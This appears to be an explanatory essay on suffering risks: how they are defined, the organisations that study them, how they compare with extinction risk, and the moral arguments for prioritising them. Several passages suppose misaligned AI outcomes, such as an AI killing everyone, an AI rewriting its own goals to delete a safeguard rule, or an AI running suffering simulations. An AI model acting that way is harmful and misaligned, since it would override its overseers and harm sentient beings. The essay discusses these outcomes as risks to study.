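# Suffering risks: what they are, how they differ from extinction risk, and whether the field neglects the history of suffering

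## What suffering risks are and where the idea came from

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. The people who study these risks mostly have in mind a distant future in which humans, or machines they built, have spread through space and the number of beings able to suffer has grown enormously. Their usual examples include the spread of wild animals to other planets, simulated worlds whose inhabitants feel pain, and conflicts between powerful AI systems. The idea took shape in the 2010s alongside the older idea of existential risk, which is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many of the first proponents of the s-risk idea were arguing with people who worried mainly about extinction.

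Writing on s-risks often discusses two other ideas, longtermism and suffering-focused ethics. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority of our time. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni divides this view into two claims, that most of the beings whose welfare counts may live in the future and that people alive now can predictably benefit them. Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the second. Suffering-focused ethics covers moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Some hold that extra suffering is acceptable only if it brings about a much larger amount of good, and others that no amount of good justifies extra suffering of the worst kind. Neither idea is part of the definition of an s-risk, so someone who rejects both can still accept that such events are possible and would be terrible.

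### Two definitions

The early definition is the one most newcomers meet. In *S-risks*, a talk at a conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, Daniel (2017) described an outcome in which severe suffering would reach cosmic proportions, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Kaj Sotala, then with the same research group as Daniel, used almost the same words in a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute. This definition measures an s-risk against the total suffering in Earth's past. Nobody has measured that total, and it slowly rises, but it does not depend on anyone's forecast.

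David Althaus and Lukas Gloor also originally used that threshold in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), the Center on Long-Term Risk paper that gave the field its vocabulary. The version they last edited in August 2019 defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Daniel's published talk now has the new wording at the top of the page and the old wording in the body.

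Expected suffering is the average amount of suffering across all possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each. For example, a 1% chance of 1,000 units of suffering and a 99% chance of 10 units give an expected total of 10 + 9.9, or 19.9 units.

The change of wording can affect whether an event counts as an s-risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all of Earth's past suffering is 1 unit and an event would add 1,000 units. Under the early definition, this event is an s-risk. Under the later one, it depends on how much suffering we expect in the future as a whole. If we expect 5,000 units, the event amounts to a fifth of that and clearly counts. If we expect 1,000,000 units, it amounts to only 0.1% and is hard to call significant.

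Althaus and Gloor specify that the comparison is with "action-relevant" suffering, meaning suffering that people can do something about, because the part beyond anyone's influence may be far larger than the rest. If 995,000 of the million units will occur whatever anyone does, the baseline drops back to 5,000, and the event is an s-risk again.

An event can also fall short of the earlier definition but arguably meet the later one. In a small future, with humanity confined to Earth and an expected total of 2 units of suffering, an event that adds half a unit falls below the historical threshold but makes up a quarter of all expected suffering. Whether it meets the later definition depends on how "cosmically" is interpreted. Some people in the field think the later definition adds to the earlier one, so the suffering must be both astronomical in amount and large relative to other expected suffering.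 On that reading, the half-unit event does not count.

The definition changed for a practical reason. People who want to reduce future suffering as much as possible have little use for a category that might include events that add comparatively little to the total, and a threshold that rises with expected future suffering excludes those events. But two people can then agree on every detail of an event and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk, because the one who expects more future suffering has a higher threshold. The early definition is much easier to use for comparisons with history.

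### Risk, scale, severity and who suffers

Both definitions specify how bad the outcome must be, but not how likely it is. Daniel told his audience that s-risks are by definition the worst risks in how many they affect and how badly, but that this does not imply that they are probable or that anyone can prevent them.

Daniel describes outcomes by their scale, which he calls scope, and their severity, a pair he borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of existential risks. Scope is the number of individuals affected, and severity is how bad the outcome is for one of them. A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope. A lifetime of inescapable torture is arguably more severe, but still affects one person. Daniel considers factory farming high in both, since the life of a hen in a battery cage is so bad that it would be better not to bring her into existence. He considers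 s-risks roughly as severe as factory farming but larger in scope.

He opened the talk with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man breaks the will of a digital copy of a woman by making her live through months of solitary confinement while a few seconds pass for him. Her suffering is severe, but it is not an s-risk because there is only one victim.

It is not fully settled whether the opposite case, enormous scale with little severity, counts as an s-risk. Daniel and Sotala both included the word "severe" in their definitions, but the later definition omits it, so a vast enough number of mild headaches would appear to qualify. Hardly anyone uses the term that way, though. DiGiovanni quotes the later definition and then describes s-risks as cases in which large numbers of future beings undergo intense, involuntary suffering. He added "involuntary", which excludes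 pain that people accept for their own purposes. The Center for Reducing Suffering says in its *About us* that its main aim is to avoid "astronomical amounts of intense suffering".

People who work on s-risks take a broad view of who can suffer. The Center for Reducing Suffering holds that suffering matters equally whoever experiences it, and it explicitly includes wild animals, invertebrates and artificial beings that might be sentient. These artificial beings are often called digital minds, meaning minds that run on a computer and might be able to suffer. Little is known about them, but they matter a great deal to the subject because a computer can copy a program far faster than any animal breeds. People disagree about whether digital minds are possible. Daniel judged that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle. DiGiovanni is more guarded,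 writing only that digital minds might be able to suffer on some theories of consciousness, and he calls this position controversial.

Which beings' suffering counts affects the threshold as well as the forecast. Counting insects rather than only humans extends the historical total from one species over a few hundred thousand years to hundreds of millions of years of animal life, so an event must be far larger to exceed it. Few authors say which total they mean, and a reader has to settle this before judging whether an imagined disaster is an s-risk in the early sense.

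### Gross and net suffering

Gross suffering is the total amount. Net suffering is what remains after happiness is subtracted. The two can rank futures in opposite orders:

- Future A has 100 units of suffering and 1,000 of happiness: gross suffering 100, net suffering −900.
- Future B has 50 units of suffering and 10 of happiness: gross suffering 50, net suffering 40.

Someone who wants as little gross suffering as possible prefers B. Someone who looks at the net figure prefers A by a wide margin.

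Both definitions of s-risk are based on the amount of suffering, without subtracting happiness. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already has 10^35 happy ones. They class it as an s-risk, although the happy beings outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one. A researcher can therefore work on s-risks and still expect the future to hold more happiness than suffering. Althaus and Gloor themselves thought this assumption correct, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally.

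The subtraction also involves a moral choice, because it assumes that one unit of happiness cancels one unit of suffering. A person's exchange rate is the number of units of happiness they think are needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. At a rate of 25, the 1,000 units of happiness in A cancel only 40 units of suffering and leave 60, while the 10 units in B cancel 0.4 and leave 49.6. B then has less net suffering than A, as well as less total suffering.

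Readers of the field's estimates can easily confuse the amount of suffering in a future with that future's overall value. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011), the American essayist whose writing started the subject, put the probability that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70%. He was counting only suffering, and says so, leaving out happiness and everything else of value. His 70% is therefore not the probability that the future will be bad overall, and could include futures that most people would be delighted to have.

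### A complaint about the name

Some readers object that the name "suffering risk" is misleading. The term covers only astronomical amounts of suffering, but nobody could guess that from the name, since the ordinary word "suffering" includes pain as minor as a toothache. "Existential risk" is clearer because its ordinary meaning is a risk to existence, so someone new to the term can guess the stakes.

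The objection is also practical, because the vocabulary has no term for lesser cases. A writer on meteor strikes can say "catastrophic risk" when the likely result is widespread destruction and "existential risk" when it is the end of humanity. A writer who imagines a future in which people farm aliens has a term for the practice on an astronomical scale, but not on a smaller, still dreadful one. "Catastrophic suffering risk" could fill the gap, but it sounds worse than "suffering risk" even though it would describe something less severe.

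The natural reply is that a missing word does less harm here than it would in the case of extinction. Extinction is a sharp threshold because nobody recovers from it, but suffering varies continuously, so a risk that just misses the definition deserves nearly the same treatment as one that just meets it. This seems right for setting priorities, but it doesn't help newcomers. It also suggests that the definition's exact wording matters less than the effort spent revising it would imply.

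### From an essay to two organisations

Tomasik wrote the first version of his essay in December 2011 and kept revising it until 2019. He thought that spreading life through the galaxy would probably multiply suffering even if humans stayed in charge, whereas many admirers of space travel assumed it would be good. The suffering could come from wildlife on terraformed planets, simulations detailed enough to contain sentient creatures, "suffering subroutines" (programs within a larger AI that resemble a brain's pain systems closely enough to count as suffering), or sources nobody had thought of yet. He expected people determined to colonise space to go ahead regardless, so he advised those who cared most about suffering to bargain with them for safeguards rather than oppose them.

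In 2013 Tomasik co-founded the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. Althaus and Gloor published their paper there in 2016. They credited Tomasik with having "essentially coined" the term, although his title used the long form, "risks of astronomical future suffering", and their paper brought the short form, "s-risks", into use. They also noted that Bostrom had used another name, "hyper-existential catastrophe". Althaus and Gloor objected that discussions of the long-term future tended to consider only extinction and utopia, and left out survival with a great deal of misery. Daniel's talk in 2017 brought the idea to a wider audience of effective altruists.

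Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded a second organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, in 2020, according to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry edited by Pablo and Leo (2020). Baumann's short book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) is the closest thing to a general introduction to the subject. He has kept using the historical threshold when explaining the idea to newcomers. He sorts s-risks by cause into incidental, agential and natural ones, and later work, including DiGiovanni's guide, uses the same categories.

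The two organisations have since moved in different directions. The Center on Long-Term Risk, an independent British charity since the end of 2021, now works almost entirely on artificial intelligence. Its *About us* page says its goal is to address worst-case risks from advanced AI, with a current focus on harmful tendencies in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. Its *Research* page, in summarising the agenda for research on AI personas, says the overall mission is to reduce s-risks.

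The Center on Long-Term Risk's work in 2026 falls into two streams, both described in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). In the experimental stream, researchers train language models and study which character traits the models pick up and carry over into new situations. They recently decided to concentrate on malevolent traits. The theoretical stream concerns "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategy each began with. For example, two parties about to fight might agree to accept the result the fight would have had and skip the damage. The center hopes AI systems could use such arrangements to avoid destructive conflicts with one another. It published a new agenda for this work in April and planned a four-week online course for August, partly because it had too few people to pursue the agenda. Of the eight fellows who joined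 its summer programme in June, seven were working on the two AI streams and one on s-risk strategy in general.

The Center for Reducing Suffering has stayed closer to ethics and to the broad question of priorities. It describes two lines of research, one developing moral views that give special weight to suffering and the other working out what people who hold those views should do in practice. Much of its activity in 2026 has been teaching. At the end of 2025 it opened applications for the second round of an introductory s-risk fellowship, as it announced in *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Roy-Stang, who works there, advertised a six-week online course on suffering-focused ethics for July and August 2026 and a survey of the suffering-reduction community.

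These organizations are small by the standards of AI research. The Center for Reducing Suffering aimed to raise $200,000 for 2026, all of it from individual donors. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which also has institutional funders, sought $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget.

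## How suffering risks differ from extinction risks

An extinction risk is a risk that humanity, or all intelligent life from Earth, dies out. Existential risk is a wider category that also includes the risk that humanity survives but loses most of its potential. Daniel said in his 2017 talk that he had seen people equate the two. Anyone who does that will overlook s-risks, because beings must exist to suffer. Whether s-risks belong in the wider category is harder to say, and depends on what counts as losing that potential.

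### Bostrom's grid

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) introduced the category of existential risk for disasters that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he reworded the second half as the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Because of the word "desirable", applying the definition requires some view about which futures are good.

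Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks by scope and severity, the two measures that Daniel later borrowed. Scope can be personal, local or global, and severity, which Bostrom calls intensity, can be endurable or terminal. A terminal risk kills people or harms them so badly that they can never live the sort of life they aspire to. For one person that could mean death or a lifetime in prison, and for a whole people, genocide or permanent enslavement. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as global but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from them.

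The most severe category in this grid is "terminal", which includes both a quick death and a lifetime of torture. Bostrom's list of existential disasters has a similar gap. He divides them into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life continues but never reaches a more advanced stage), shrieks (an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a sliver of what was possible and desirable) and whimpers (an advanced civilisation gradually loses what people value). Somebody survives in most of these, but Bostrom describes the survivors' futures mainly by how much good is missing from them. He comes closer to s-risks in a parenthesis about an uploaded human mind that seizes power, saying that a world built around its preferences could be "worse than worthless".

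Daniel's version of the grid extends scope beyond future human generations to all sentient life in the universe, and severity beyond outcomes that remove everything valuable to those that also add a great deal that is bad in itself. He put s-risks at the far corner, beyond extinction on both axes but still inside the existential region, which made them the worst kind of existential risk.

This argument has a gap because the grid shows how an outcome affects its victims, whereas Bostrom's definition concerns the future as a whole. For example, a trillion beings could suffer horribly while a far larger number flourish.

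### Is every s-risk an existential risk?

Daniel came to accept this point. In a passage he updated in June 2019, he asked readers to imagine a universe with suffering in one quarter and happiness in the other three. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity reaching its full potential, in which case it would be an s-risk but not an existential catastrophe.

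Mixed futures of this kind are plausible. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, raises the possibility that different groups will divide up space and run their shares according to their own values. One group might build a near-paradise while another uses its share to produce misery.

Whether such a future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) reviews the main candidates. It doesn't discuss s-risks by name, but they would count as existential catastrophes under some of these definitions and not others.

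The narrowest candidate definition counts only the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth as a catastrophe. It includes "premature" because the physics of the universe will eventually end all life, and it uses "life" rather than "the human species" because our descendants, or even machines, might carry on whatever made humans important. Under this definition, no amount of suffering makes an event a catastrophe. Greaves finds it too narrow for a simpler reason: it leaves out disasters such as a permanent world dictatorship under which most people live badly.

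Greaves's next candidate definitions are based on lost value. Under these definitions, an event is a catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The full value is the difference in value between having that future and humanity going painlessly extinct at once. Greaves suggests that a large fraction could mean 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

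Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the future people otherwise expect is worth 100. At the 90% threshold, an event is a catastrophe if it leaves a future worth less than 10. An event that leads to a universe full of torment, worth −500, qualifies because the loss is 600, six times the loss from extinction.

It is less clear whether Daniel's mixed universe is an existential catastrophe. Suppose the expected future consists of 100 regions with one unit of happiness each, and an event turns 25 of them into regions with one unit of suffering each. If one unit of happiness cancels one unit of suffering, the result is worth 75 − 25, or 50, so half the value is lost and the event is not a catastrophe at the 90% threshold. But for someone who thinks it takes three units of happiness to cancel one of suffering, the result is worth 75 − 75, or nothing, and the event is as bad as extinction. Two people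 can therefore agree on every fact about the event, and that it is an s-risk, but disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

The calculation also assumes that the event made things worse than expected. If people had expected a quarter of the universe to suffer all along, there would be no loss, and so no catastrophe under Greaves's definitions, whatever anyone's exchange rate. Those definitions require a fall in value, whereas the early definition of an s-risk is based on the amount of suffering, which can be enormous without any fall.

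Greaves prefers to measure the loss in expected value (an average over possible futures, like expected suffering) rather than in the value that eventually results. Otherwise, helping someone across the road could count as an existential catastrophe if it led, through an unlikely chain of events, to a tyranny a century later.

This version also needs care, because an event can be evidence of a disaster without causing it. In one of her examples, a dictatorship takes over the world and secretly makes itself permanent, while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. If they learned the truth, their estimate of the future's value would fall sharply, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover. She therefore considers only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. The same distinction seems important for digital minds. If researchers discovered that billions of programs already in use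 were suffering, the discovery would be terrible news, but the disaster would be the suffering itself, and discovering it might be the first step towards ending it.

Greaves also considers how long a catastrophe has to last to count. In her example, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in unrelieved torture. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, expected value falls as much as it would from extinction. But Greaves's preferred definition requires the loss to be permanent, to keep the term focused on realistic dangers, so it excludes this case. She acknowledges that the case is unrealistic, but it fits the historical definition of an s-risk about as well as any case could.

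Bostrom's own definition refers to lost potential, which Greaves thinks is best understood as expected value. If potential instead meant the best future still possible, humanity would have lost none under a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, or in a universe of torment with a slim chance of rescue. Defining potential as how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could from now on would leave out disasters that consist of people continuing to act badly, such as factory farming on a galactic scale.

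So Daniel's original claim is true of s-risks that permanently leave the future as a whole close to worthless or worse, but not of many mixed futures or of suffering that ends. On the narrowest definition, it is false of every s-risk that doesn't also involve extinction.

Greaves's value-based definitions also have a problem because they use extinction as the yardstick, and not everyone thinks extinction would be bad. Suppose a pessimist expects a future worth −100. Extinction, worth 0, would be an improvement of 100, or a loss of −100. The formula calls an event an existential catastrophe if its loss is greater than 90% of the loss from extinction, so the threshold here is −90. An event that raises the future's value to −50 has a loss of −50, which is greater than −90, so this improvement counts as an existential catastrophe while extinction does not. Greaves avoids this result by assuming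 that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says that people who reject the assumption will need a different yardstick. The early definition of an s-risk uses the suffering in Earth's past as its yardstick, so optimists and pessimists can both use it.

### Four combinations

A future can contain extinction, astronomical suffering, both or neither. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety researchers), sorts existential risks this way. The table follows the entry's layout, but with different cases in the top right and bottom left cells.

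| | Humanity dies out | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Astronomical suffering** | An AI with the wrong goals kills everyone and simulates many alien civilisations whose members suffer | Humans settle the galaxy and rely on vast numbers of digital workers that suffer but cannot communicate it |
| **No astronomical suffering** | An engineered pandemic kills everyone | An AI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their development but causes no immense suffering |

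For the top right cell, ignoranceprior and colleagues give the example of an AI that fills the universe with severe suffering. That is certainly an s-risk, but it is hard to see where the surviving humans would live. The example of the digital workers, adapted from Daniel's worry that the first sentient AIs might be "voiceless", shows the difference from extinction better, because the humans in that galaxy may be thriving and unaware that anything is wrong.

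A pandemic that killed all humans would cause terrible suffering, but only to the people alive at the time. It would end human experience and prevent the experiences of everyone who might have come after, though wild animals would live much as before. An s-risk would instead add bad experiences, usually by adding beings who have them.

Whether the top left cell counts as extinction depends on what has to die out. The humans are gone, but if the simulated aliens are intelligent and sentient, and a machine from Earth created them, then intelligent life from Earth arguably still exists. This might not be extinction under Greaves's narrowest definition.

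The bottom right cell includes much more than its example suggests. The wiki entry covers only existential risks, but most ordinary disasters and every future that goes well also belong in this cell.

### Hyperexistential risk

Writers on AI safety also use the term "hyperexistential risk", which differs slightly from "s-risk". Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He defines a hyperexistential risk as any AGI outcome worse than the AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, which stand for a future with no value, good or bad.

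Yudkowsky was concerned with how to design such a system. Suppose its programmers wrote down everything humans value as a mathematical function, V, and told the AI to maximize it. A single sign error would make the AI minimize V instead, using a full description of human values to work against them. Even without an error, anyone who wanted to blackmail the AI could see that the most effective threat was to bring about the worst possible outcome according to V.

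He considers giving the AI a decoy. Its programmers could tell it that the worst thing in the world is a piece of paper with a certain string of characters on it, so that if the AI's goals were reversed, it would fill the universe with harmless paper. He doesn't think this would work, because an AI that could revise its own goals would realise that only the rule made the paper dangerous, and would delete the rule. He would prefer an early AGI to carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects in general, without being given a detailed account of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death. No simple error could then point it towards such an outcome.

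According to ignoranceprior and colleagues, all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential, but it isn't clear that all hyperexistential risks are s-risks. The first claim holds for a universe filled with suffering, but not for Daniel's mixed universe, which many people would prefer to paperclips. The doubt about the second seems justified. If an AI tormented a few thousand people for a century and turned everything else into paperclips, the result would be worse than paperclips alone but would involve far less suffering than Earth's past. An s-risk also doesn't have to involve AGI.

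A more important disagreement concerns how easily such outcomes could happen. Yudkowsky regards hyperexistential catastrophes as a small target, because most goals an AI might have would lead it merely to kill everyone, and only an AI that specifically sought out or identified terrible outcomes would produce them, though he adds "we sure hope so". Daniel thought that even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might run sentient simulations to learn about paperclip production, or create worker programs that learn through something like pain. That would be a hyperexistential catastrophe by Yudkowsky's definition, since it is worse than a universe of paperclips with no suffering. But suffering would not be the AI's goal, and keeping human values out of its design would not prevent the suffering. If Daniel is right, such catastrophes could happen considerably more easily than Yudkowsky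 hoped.

### When reducing one risk raises the other

Some work reduces both kinds of risk, and Daniel mentions parts of technical AI safety and AI policy as examples. He also thinks international cooperation could help prevent conflicts that might lead to an s-risk. Other measures affect only one kind. Disaster shelters make extinction less likely but, roughly speaking, don't change how the future goes if humanity survives. An AI that was certain to shut down after 1,000 years couldn't cause suffering for millions of years, but it could still kill everyone in its first week.

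A measure that makes human survival more likely can also make an s-risk more likely, because it increases the chance of a future in which one could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pandemic has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity, and that an s-risk has a 5% chance of happening if humanity survives. The overall chance of an s-risk is then 5% of 80%, or 4%. If shelters cut the chance of extinction to 10%, the chance of an s-risk rises to 4.5%.

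The result can be different if the threat is AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI kills everyone, and that such an AI would have a 10% chance of going on to create astronomical suffering. The chance of astronomical suffering is then 2% from such an AI and 4% from the futures in which humanity survives, or 6% in total. Halving the chance of extinction changes these figures to 1% and 4.5%, which lowers the total to 5.5%. So preventing extinction may raise or lower the risk of astronomical suffering, depending on what would have killed everyone and what would have happened next.

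Yudkowsky's design advice could involve the opposite trade-off. An AI that knows little about human values is less likely to bring about a fate worse than death, but it might be more likely to fail to recognise something important and destroy it. He thinks general caution about side effects can make up for the missing knowledge. If it can't, his design would lower the first risk but raise the second.

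### Maxipok

Bostrom's 2002 paper ends with a rule of thumb for people who want to act in the interest of humanity as a whole. The rule, which he calls "maxipok", is to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He describes it as a kind of satisficing rule, meaning that it aims for a good enough result rather than the best one. He didn't mean it as an absolute principle, since there are moral aims besides preventing global disaster, but he thought it would help people set better priorities.

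Bostrom contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Nobody can rule out extinction completely, so he reasons that followers of maximin should do whatever would be best if extinction were about to happen, and "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". This assumes that extinction is the worst possible outcome. If a universe of torment is also possible, that is the worst case, and a follower of maximin would have to work on s-risks instead.

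Maxipok puts all outcomes into two groups, okay and not okay, and ignores differences within each group. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of how ignoring differences among okay outcomes can lead to a worse choice. Terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments can remove the 1% risk of extinction by forming a strong world government. But that government would be more authoritarian and would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, refusing has an expected value of 99, while accepting guarantees 95. A follower of maxipok would still accept, because that removes the risk of disaster.

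The paper separates the two effects with a formula. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The letter b marks the values if someone simply wastes the time or money available, and x marks the values if they take the action in question:

Overall impact = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first part is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of making the future better if catastrophe is avoided. For the world government, the first is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a total of −4. Someone who follows maxipok considers only whether P goes up.

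This does little harm if every likely future is either very good or nearly worthless, because then K hardly varies. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes that they do, partly because groups with different values may divide space among themselves, and partly because decisions made this century could lead to lock-in, in which values or institutions become so entrenched that later generations can't change them. If a mixed future counts as okay, maxipok gives no reason to prefer a version of it without the suffering.

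The differences among disasters matter even more for s-risks. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of causing extinction, another has a 9% chance of causing a universe full of torment, and everything is fine otherwise. Under maxipok, the second policy is better because it has the higher chance of an okay outcome. The paper's formula doesn't solve this problem, since it has no term for how bad a catastrophe would be. Turning a 10% chance of universal torment into a 10% chance of painless extinction would change neither P nor K, so the formula would give an impact of zero.

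But catastrophes can vary enormously in how bad they are, as another example in the paper shows. All the resources of the solar system are about to be used to support a huge number of beings who will live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone can accept this or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins or make the population of sufferers ten times larger. If ten times as many sufferers is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the painless ending is above 90%. (The paper gives the condition as a chance below 0.1, which is correct for the chance of the larger population.) On these numbers, the difference in badness between the larger and smaller populations of sufferers is nine times the difference between the smaller population and extinction, yet maxipok treats all three outcomes as equally bad.

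## Moral arguments for attention alongside extinction

If disasters can differ this much in how bad they are, anyone with limited time and money has to compare work that makes humanity more likely to survive with work that makes survival less likely to lead to torment. Several arguments support giving the second kind of work a share of the effort. They start from different assumptions, so someone who rejects one argument can still accept another.

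### The lottery argument

In their paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A tiny share of the tickets are futures that almost anybody would call a utopia. The better ones hold a lot of happiness and perhaps some serious suffering, and the worst hold suffering on a scale nobody has ever seen. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

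1. Preventing extinction makes it more likely that there will be a future, but often does little to improve that future.
2. By a person's own values, it therefore does good only if the ratio of happiness to suffering they expect is greater than their exchange rate.
3. People with suffering-focused values have high exchange rates, so the lottery is less attractive to them.
4. They should therefore try to reduce the number of terrible tickets instead of buying as many tickets as possible.

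Someone who expects ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering should want more tickets if their exchange rate is 5, but not if it is 20. Psychologists have tried to measure people's exchange rates in experiments, but the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is just as uncertain. Some prominent effective altruists privately put it at 1,000,000 to 1, according to Althaus and Gloor, who thought this far too high because nobody understands the distant future well enough to be that confident.

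A small doubt can change such a ratio greatly. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the future holds a million units of happiness and one of suffering, but leaves a 1% chance that it holds half a million of each. Expected happiness is then 995,000 and expected suffering about 5,000, a ratio of roughly 200 to 1. Most people would still consider this a good gamble, but someone who needs 1,000 units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering no longer would.

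The first premise is the most vulnerable, since some measures against extinction also reduce s-risks. Althaus and Gloor largely accept this, and think greater global stability would probably improve both humanity's chances of survival and the quality of the future. They worry more about disaster shelters, because a civilisation that rebuilt itself after a catastrophe might have worse values and more dangerous arms races than ours. The argument is therefore more useful for judging particular measures than for judging extinction prevention in general.

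### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that a surviving future holds 100 units of happiness. There is a 95% chance that this future holds only 1 unit of suffering and a 5% chance that it holds 1,000. Extinction counts as 0. The value of the future is then:

Probability of survival × (happiness − weight × expected suffering)

The weight is the exchange rate between happiness and suffering, and for now it is 1, so they count equally. If humanity survives, expected suffering is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.95 units. A surviving future is then worth 100 − 50.95 = 49.05 on average, and raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% adds a hundredth of that, or about 0.49.

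Lowering the chance of the bad future from 5% to 4% removes a hundredth of the difference between 1,000 and 1, which is 9.99 units. This only matters if humanity survives, so the gain is 80% of 9.99, or about 8.0. Reducing s-risk by one percentage point is therefore worth about sixteen times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point, even to someone who gives suffering no special weight.

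The result changes if the bad future holds only 100 units of suffering:

| | Bad future with 1,000 units | Bad future with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Expected suffering if humanity survives | 50.95 | 5.95 |
| Gain from one point more survival | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Gain from one point less of the bad future | 7.99 | 0.79 |
| Weight at which survival stops adding value | about 2 | about 17 |

Preventing extinction now ranks slightly higher. With equal weights, the ranking reverses when the bad future holds about 117 units of suffering, a little more than the happiness in the same future. So people who think the worst futures would be far more intense or more crowded than the good ones have a reason to work on s-risks without holding an unusual moral view.

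The last row shows how much the weight given to suffering matters. In the first case, survival stops adding value once suffering counts about twice as much as happiness, because 2 × 50.95 is slightly more than 100. Many people would give extreme suffering at least that much weight. In the second case, suffering would have to count about seventeen times as much as happiness before survival stopped adding value.

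Unlike maxipok, this calculation accounts for how bad each disaster is, but it assumes that reducing either risk by one percentage point takes the same effort. It might be easier to compare cutting each risk by a tenth. Extinction risk then falls from 20% to 18%, and the chance of the bad future from 5% to 4.5%. In the first case, these changes are worth about 1.0 and 4.0, so s-risk reduction is only four times as valuable. In the second, they are worth about 1.9 and 0.4, so reducing extinction risk is much more valuable. The 5% is also a guess, and critics complain that such reasoning lets a tiny probability of an enormous outcome decide everything.

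### Suffering that no happiness outweighs

The example assumes that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows that two fairly ordinary judgements lead to the opposite view.

The first judgement is that some number of utterly tortured lives, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The second is that adding happy people to the world makes it worse if we also add enough people with even mildly bad lives. Mogensen also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C then A is at least as good as C, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

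The first step of the proof is that a single tortured life must be worse than any number of mildly bad lives. If it were no worse than, say, a million of them, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million mildly bad ones, which contradicts the first judgement. By the second judgement, for any number of blissful lives, some number of mildly bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all of those mildly bad lives, so it outweighs any amount of bliss.

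Mogensen doesn't ask anyone to accept this conclusion. He thinks its greatest drawback is that it seems to favour extinction. He cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people, and it would be surprising if none of them had a life that bad. Someone who accepts the conclusion could set the threshold for a tortured life so low that perhaps nobody will ever live one. They could also point out that, even if extinction ranks as the better outcome, people may have other reasons to preserve humanity.

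Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to accept something uncomfortable too. They could say that enough mildly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. Or they could say that some lives are so good that they justify adding any number of lives that are barely not worth living. I suspect most people have never had to choose between these views.

### Moral uncertainty

Extreme, involuntary suffering is bad on nearly every moral view, but creating a vast number of happy people is important on far fewer. So someone unsure which view is right still has a reason to work on s-risks. Althaus and Gloor picture a "moral parliament", in which each view gets votes in proportion to how likely a person thinks it is to be true. They expect reducing suffering to get many votes.

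Daniel acknowledges, though, that plausible moral views may differ about how important it is to prevent suffering in a mostly happy universe. Every member of the parliament could support work on s-risks and still rank something else first.

A more serious objection comes from the method of expected moral value, which multiplies what is at stake on each moral view by the probability that the view is true. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, apply this method to choices that affect how many people will exist. On the total view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare. A critical-level view is similar, but counts only the welfare above some fixed level in each life. Greaves and Ord find that as the number of lives at stake grows, the method increasingly favours whatever these two views recommend, even for someone who thinks they are probably false.

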